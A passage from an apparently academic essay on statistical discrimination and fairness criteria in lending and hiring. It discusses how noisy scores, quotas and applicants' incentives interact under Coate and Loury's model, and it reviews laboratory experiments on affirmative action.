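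This model has no measurement error, so it offers only indirect evidence about errors in scores. A group that expected evaluators to overlook its merit would also expect less from its effort, but because it had a lower chance of selection, not because it valued the place less. Lending may also differ from hiring. Celis and colleagues point out that disadvantaged groups may gain more than others from credit because they have fewer alternatives, in which case they would make more effort.

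### Which fixed-score results survive

The earlier results still hold for current applicants, whose skills are already settled. A lender's decision today can't change how they prepared, so the outcome curve correctly describes their gains and losses. The results become less certain when later applicants know the rule and can respond to it.

Applicants' incentives strengthen the case for a criterion when scores are far too low. In the constructed lending example with five score levels, a lender that reads A's scores two levels too low refuses the whole group, so nobody in A can get a loan by improving one level. Under either criterion, the lender accepts the members of A with true scores of 4 and 5, which gives those with a true score of 3 a reason to improve. The same argument applies when a lender's discounting or faulty records exclude everyone in A.

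Small groups also remain the most exposed to harm. In both the lending example and Coate and Loury's model, institutions comply mainly by lowering the standard for the smaller group.

When applicants respond to incentives, the effect of random noise can reverse. With fixed scores, more noise lowers the outcome curve and leaves less room for a criterion to help. In Coate and Loury's model, equal selection rates are safest when the test is uninformative, because applicants then have little incentive to become qualified and a lower standard takes little away. An accurate test gives them a strong incentive, which a quota can destroy.

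Applicants' incentives also change the effect of taking noisy scores at face value. When scores are fixed, an institution that does this just chooses worse applicants than one that discounts the scores for noise. But if employers in the pay example took A's scores at face value, an extra point of skill would earn a full point of pay, and A would train as much as B.

Incentives also make bias harder to find in outcome data. In the pay example with separate scales, A's lower average skill is real, and comparing pay with performance would show that employers predict correctly for both groups. But noise in the test caused the skill gap, and making the test as accurate for A as for B would remove it. A comparison that holds skill fixed therefore understates the benefit of better data.

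### Laboratory evidence

*Experimenting with Affirmative Action* (Kidd, Carlin and Pot, 2008) tested Coate and Loury's model in a laboratory. The experiments easily reproduced one outcome the theory allows, the removal of the negative belief, but not the other, the patronizing equilibrium. Participants invested more than the theory predicts, which *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action* (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007) attributes to a certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to certain outcomes. This is some evidence that quotas weaken effort less than the model implies, but people deciding whether to spend years on training may not behave like participants in a short experiment.

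Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2018), in *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, first created statistical discrimination in lab interactions between firms and workers, then paid firms for hiring from the disfavoured group. They varied the subsidy's size and duration, but all versions had nearly the same effect and practically eliminated discriminatory hiring. Discrimination largely returned once the subsidies ended, which fits Coate and Loury's warning about temporary gains.

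Both experiments concern discrimination sustained by beliefs and the policies that might end it, so neither shows that noisier measurement of one group causes its members to invest less. The field evidence doesn't show this either. Braun and colleagues observed employers' responses to fictitious applicants, who could not invest in anything, and Blattner and Nelson simulated lending with more precise scores but did not measure how borrowers would change their behaviour. To separate the effect of noise from those of low expectations, unequal schooling or employers' prejudice, a study would have to change the accuracy of a test for one group, tell people in advance, and record how much they then invest.
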